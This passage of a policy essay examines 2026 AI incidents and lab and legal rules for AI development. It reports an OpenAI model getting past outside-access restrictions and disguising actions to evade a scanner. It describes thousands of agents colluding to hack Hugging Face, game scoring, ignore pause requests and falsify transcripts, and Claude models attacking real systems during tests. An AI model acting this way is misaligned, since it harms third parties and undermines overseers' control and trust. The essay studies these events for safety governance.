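Of these cases, OpenAI's incident with a long-running model is the closest to Drexler's inner loop, because the model was doing basic AI research. It was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The long-running model devised a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model.

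OpenAI had told the model to report its result only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results publicly. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, and the number of training steps fell from 3,030 to 2,890 over those entries. Within weeks, the technique had spread through the public record from OpenAI's research loop to a rival's model. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six entries while another company, Prime Intellect, was evaluating it on the contest.

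Nobody was hurt, and the contest probably benefited. But Drexler's separation works only while techniques stay private, and here a research system published one. The technique was a harmless learning rate schedule, though a method for removing a model's safeguards with little effort would have been just as easy to publish.

In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions to evade a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, since each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence does something nobody would approve. The monitoring of information flows and resources that Drexler describes would have to track a system's work over hours or days.

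### During testing

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

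The agents were supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board that one agent had set up, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for the intended flaw, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

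The episode suggests that collusion does not need unusual conditions. These agents were copies of a few models, many had impossible tasks, and they had found a place to leave messages. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model on one test will meet most of those conditions by default. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. Others risked their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group.

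The collusion had weak points, as Drexler would expect. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinating agents ended their runs without finding anything useful about the scoring. But by then the agents had reached Hugging Face's production systems, so the group didn't have to be stable for long.

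Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. On July 19, OpenAI found the agents after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. By then, they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Tests that were connected by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Among 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, the company found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it encounters a real target, because many of the runs presumably never involved one.

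Each model had instructions saying that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, this was false. The three models reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it took credentials or gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
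- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When its reasoning concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

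Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked after being given a false description of where they were. That is a fair account of the early part of each run, but a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which kept going after the description was clearly false. Anthropic says its newest model behaved best, but cautions against concluding much from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison.

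The cause made little difference to the victims. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

Outside testing can go wrong in similar ways. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's hacking tests. In one, the model used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The testers had not told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access, which the institute identified as a possible contributing cause.

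More may come out about the July incident. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that the agents had run a wider campaign than OpenAI first disclosed, including taking over public websites to coordinate. The letter also cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but they examined only part of the incident.

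Hacking tests don't fit neatly into Drexler's division, because they are neither basic research nor work ordered by a client. But he counts observing the abilities of finished components as monitoring, which was the purpose of these tests. The worst incidents of the year therefore happened during an activity meant to make the rest of development safer. Cancelling the tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a laboratory would then release models without knowing what they can do.

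### Faults that leave with the product

An insulated laboratory would still release its models, and any bad habits they had learned in training could go with them.

The July attack may be a small-scale example. The unreleased model had been trained with rewards for complicated forms of cheating, and it used similar techniques when OpenAI later tested it. OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed. It has not described a matching model trained without those rewards, which would be the obvious way to check.

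Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to misbehave more widely. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in July 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model's traits could pass to a student model through training data unrelated to those traits. These experiments show that faults can spread in this way, but not how often it happens in ordinary development, where nobody is trying to produce the effect.

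If a trait can be passed on through unrelated data, checking the data for objectionable content won't reveal it. Testers have to examine the finished model and know what to look for. The health service would test its translator on leaflets, but it would have no reason to test whether the translator looks for ways around the restrictions on its computer when it can't complete a job. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its long-running model, whose failures its existing tests had missed.

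Safeguards around a model can hide or contain a fault. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during hacking tests. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. So a model may be reasonably safe for customers even though this behavior makes it dangerous inside the laboratory. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that a system is most dangerous after release. The safety of a released product is therefore weak evidence that the process that made it was safe.

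### Replies open to Drexler

Drexler could say that people chose to connect these systems to the world, which is true for some of the incidents. OpenAI's agents could use an internal service that fetched software from the internet, because some tasks required installing software. Better insulation was available, since a laboratory can keep copies of software and web pages on computers with no outside connection. None of the incidents shows that this is impossible, so Drexler's "need not" still holds.

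But Anthropic's connection was a mistake, and OpenAI's training run in September already used a stored copy of the web. Insulation that is slightly imperfect may fail completely when enough agents test it. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

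If agents can leave messages for one another, one agent's success is enough for all of them. Drexler treated insulation as a property of how research is organised. In 2026 it was a security barrier that capable systems were trying to get past, and such barriers need constant upkeep. Drexler's argument doesn't remove the reasons a laboratory in a hurry has for leaving connections open.

He could also object that the agents were general models, and that a component that only proposed learning-rate schedules would not be able to publish its results on a website. This seems right, and it is his strongest reply for the research incident, since a narrow search program might have found the same schedule. But the objection offers little protection while developers build with general models, and it is weaker for testing. A system specialised in finding software flaws would have the skill that the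 July attack required, though it might have been worse at organising 700 others.

Another reply is that these tasks lacked some of the limits Drexler expects an objective to have. ExploitGym's agents had a narrow purpose, but some were allowed an enormous amount of computation and had no acceptable way to give up. Anthropic's instructions set no limit on where a model could look for the hidden text. On this view, the incidents support Drexler's advice because they show what happens when developers leave out such limits.

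That defends the advice well, but it weakens his argument that a system with a bounded task has no use for extra resources, because a system that can't finish its task loses nothing by collecting them. Some of the July agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. None of them needed a lasting goal or the ability to rewrite itself to do this.

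Drexler's view of monitoring is the best supported. OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. When it later applied its current version to the records, it found the program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such a program sits outside the loop and slows nothing down until it raises an alarm, as Drexler said.

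The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the program using what it learned from the incident. Monitoring of this kind also depends on accurate records. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. The investigators could tell because the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and left their written reasoning alone. A monitor that reads this reasoning would lose much of its value if agents falsified it too.

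## Rules that attach to development instead of to products

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule that applied only to products would not have covered them. So whether companies and lawmakers treat the capacity to develop AI as a hazard in its own right depends largely on when their rules start to apply.

Suppose a company sells only narrow systems, such as the translator for the small language, and builds them with a general system that it keeps on its own computers. Under a release rule, the company must check the translator before the health service gets it. A training rule applies to the general system during training, and an internal-use rule applies once staff or other AI systems start working with it. If only the release rule exists, the company can pass every check on a harmless translator without anyone outside examining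 the general system.

The word "deployment" can hide this difference. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses it both for releasing a system to users and for applying it to real-world tasks, so a company that fills orders with its builder has deployed the builder. Some laws count only release to outsiders as deployment, and by that definition the same company has deployed only the translator.

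Training rules are difficult to set because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. The large laboratories deal with this by testing models during development and tightening their rules when a model reaches a set level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, found that they include conditions for halting development as well as release.

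### Thresholds for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

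The acceleration test requires progress at twice the normal rate. Anthropic means two years' progress in one year, which is a stricter condition than doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. At double the rate, the year's gain is

$$9 \times 9 = 81 \text{ times}$$

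The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. If a company reached an 81-fold gain by buying nine times as much computing power and making its algorithms nine times as efficient, half of the extra gain, on a logarithmic scale, would come from the additional chips. Whether automation caused enough of the doubling to count as substantial would be a matter of judgment.

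OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this faster pace, which the company must be able to sustain for several months.

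If a generation normally took twenty weeks, a laboratory that used AI to cut this to ten would meet Anthropic's acceleration test but fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup, to four weeks. The comparison is rough because the two baselines differ. OpenAI's speed test also takes effect late by design. A company producing a generation every four weeks would have produced three more by the time it had confirmed the pace for three months. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator and pairs it with the test for a superhuman research scientist, which is supposed to give earlier warning.

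The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two critical levels for AI research. A model reached one if its use had substantially sped up AI progress, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the safeguards for these levels from external launches to internal use because "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps critical levels for AI research and adds lower "tracked" levels in certain domains to help the company spot risks earlier.

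The companies also differ in what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

| Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, test its own safeguards, and publish the results with at least one outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard |
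| OpenAI, Critical | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, AI research levels | Strengthen security and make a case that the risk is acceptable, including for large-scale internal use |

The consequence of reaching OpenAI's Critical level is the firmest, because it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's stated reason is that a major acceleration of AI development could produce new abilities and risks faster than its oversight could identify them. The rule treats a model's ability to develop AI as dangerous even before anyone uses it to make a harmful product.

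But the thresholds mostly measure one part of that capacity, the speed at which a laboratory improves its own models. The agent that taught Gemma to write Python for about $35 would fall far below all of them. So would a builder that could produce a convincing fraud system in an afternoon, unless it also sped up AI research as a whole. The companies have separate thresholds for weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for hacking, so these would cover some harmful orders. But the companies have no thresholds for the range of systems a process can build or the cost of building them, which is how Drexler's model defines development capacity.

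No laboratory has announced that a model has crossed its highest threshold for AI research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The same month, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems drive successive generations of AI by themselves, was not happening, though AI was already speeding up parts of the research. OpenAI's statement is therefore evidence about its Critical level, but a laboratory that had passed High could truthfully say the same.

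### Who decides

The companies apply these thresholds themselves. Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether the responsible model had already reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that if an escape, a newly discovered flaw and an attack on another company didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain the threshold. Working from the same facts, another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gave an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

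In August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra. It then paused some work instead of halting all development. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security, and a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems. This may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, designed the safeguards and judged that they met it.

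Outside scrutiny has been weakest for AI research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that, according to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside evaluators helped test for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but not self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the company's new early-warning levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

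Anthropic has more detailed review arrangements, but they depend partly on its own assessment of its models. Its risk reports must cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy guarantees a full outside review only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. A mistaken finding that the model was below the threshold could therefore also remove that guarantee, though the trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at any time.

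Even a correct finding might not stop development. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Some of its other commitments depend on competitors taking similar precautions, and in other cases it says it would strongly consider pausing. Anthropic says it limits its commitments this way because if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.

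### Pauses in training

During 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its development work several times, which shows that a laboratory can stop this work before a product exists.

| When | What OpenAI paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed July 20 | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring of whole work sessions |
| After the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | It reviewed each workload and restarted some under new controls |
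| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks |
| Announced August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It kept the run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The halt lasted 11 days |

The first row comes from the disclosure about that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the next three, and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the length of the September halt. Every pause on the list followed a security failure or evidence of a dangerous ability, not a finding about AI research, so the self-improvement threshold has not yet been tested in practice.

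At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the training pause. It hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and use it for later versions. The decision kept the model from customers, but unlike under a training pause, its development could continue.

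According to the August announcement, OpenAI also requires continuous monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors read signals inside the model and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. At that rate, a laboratory running models on 1,000 processors would need another 200 for monitoring, which a rival that skipped monitoring could use for research.

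### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would instead apply this kind of argument during training, while the system is still changing.

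A safety case is harder to make for a model in training than for an aircraft, because the aircraft's design is fixed, whereas the model may gain an ability halfway through a run that it didn't have when the company wrote the case. OpenAI admits the difficulty and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A training run therefore needs limits that hold even if the model becomes more capable than expected, and a plan for stopping if those limits fail.

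In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this includes fixing training tasks that reward cheating and tracking whether models recognise tests. OpenAI also wants automated graders kept from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can edit.

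*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review a case for a training run. A colleague who didn't write the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company's oversight committee has access to the case. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and a new flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on the case.

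This would deal with part of what went wrong on September 20, when OpenAI's safety case rested on a false assumption and staff were slow to stop the run. By November, OpenAI had built a control system that, according to IT之家, can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. But a fast switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, so the automatic pause may matter more. The dissent report should help with assumptions nobody has questioned, but its author works for the same company and may share them.

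The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Under these rules, our imaginary company would have to justify the builder when it started using the builder itself, even if it sold only translators. The rules are OpenAI's own, and it can change them.

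### Where the laws apply

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates systems and models that companies put on the market or into service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

The Act does apply to the training of some general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross this threshold. Providers of such models must also assess risks that arise from development. But a provider is someone who places a model on the market, so these duties depend on an actual or planned release.

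Whether the duties on general-purpose models apply to the company with the translator would depend largely on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. The company could argue that the builder is internal. A regulator could reply that the builder is essential to every translator the company sells. The regulator seems to have the better argument while the builder is filling orders, but a weaker one if the company uses it only to find new training methods.

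California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". They must also review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule.

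The law still separates this from release. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they deploy it. A large developer that kept its builder in house would have to send the state a confidential summary, but wouldn't have to tell the public what the builder could do. A smaller company might not have to do either. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes help with weapons, serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The list doesn't include a sudden acceleration of AI research, although that could lead to harms that are on it.

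New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a release rule. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that made it much more like California's. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates a state office to oversee the developers. It shares the main gap in California's law, which is that a company below the size limits could have a powerful builder and still avoid the strictest duties.

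| Law | What brings the rules into effect | What it could miss in a company that sells only narrow products |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly release or putting into service, with some duties reaching back into training | A builder that the company uses only for research |
| California's SB 53 | Training above $10^{26}$ operations, then internal use and release | A builder below the limits, and public information about a larger one |
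| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |

OpenAI's compliance follows the same division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European and Californian requirements, covers the models it releases but covers internal models only in some cases. When it published the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some practices in its Preparedness Framework "go beyond current legal requirements". The strongest rules on development are therefore mostly voluntary.

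### Should the law reach into research?

Anthropic's policy contains a strong argument for attaching rules to development. According to the policy, AI systems that companies use heavily and that have access to sensitive assets may be able to influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If a system tampered with either, a check on the finished product might rely on evidence that the system had already altered. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so reviewers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated it.

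Release rules also rely on customers and outside testers to find problems, but a builder that stays in house has no customers or outside testers. If the builder gave one company a large lead in developing everything else, the public might learn about it only from how quickly the company's products appeared. Drexler's worry about concentrated development capacity also applies, since a company can gain power from a builder without selling it.

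One argument against regulating AI research is that most experiments affect nobody outside the laboratory. Researchers also often can't tell a regulator what they expect to find. Recital 25 of the AI Act justifies the Act's research exemption on the grounds that the law should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research. Requiring approval for each experiment would also put people back in the research loop, causing the delay that Drexler wanted to avoid.

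Research rules could also slow safety work. The pause stopped OpenAI's safety and alignment workloads too, so after the July incident the company gave them priority in moving to its new systems. Inspectors of unreleased models would also need access to weights, training methods and security weaknesses, and thieves could try to steal this information from them.

Setting a threshold based on computing power is also difficult. A lower threshold covers more universities and small companies, while a high one misses people who adapt open-weight models using little computing power, the task for which automated building currently works best. California's threshold is a reasonable way to find the few companies training the largest models, but it is a poor measure of what a finished development process can build.

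These objections count more against licensing research as a subject than against rules for particular conditions, such as running thousands of agents with little supervision, connecting them to the internet, or letting them work on the training of their successors. Anthropic's requirement to report on models used for large-scale autonomous research has a trigger of this kind. It would cover a company that gave a general builder control of its research programme, even if the company sold only translators, but not a student who fine-tuned a translator on a laptop. The rule would also preserve Drexler's distinction between basic research and applications, because it would apply where the research might affect the world directly.

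The competitive objection is harder to answer with a company policy. If monitoring requires a fifth more computing power, each laboratory has a reason to wait for the others to adopt it first. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis from December 1, describes OpenAI's proposal for limits that would apply to all leading developers. Each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding an agreed level of capability, and the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the level or how a developer would pass the check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could make their rules more alike, but a company that stayed out would still be bound only by the law.
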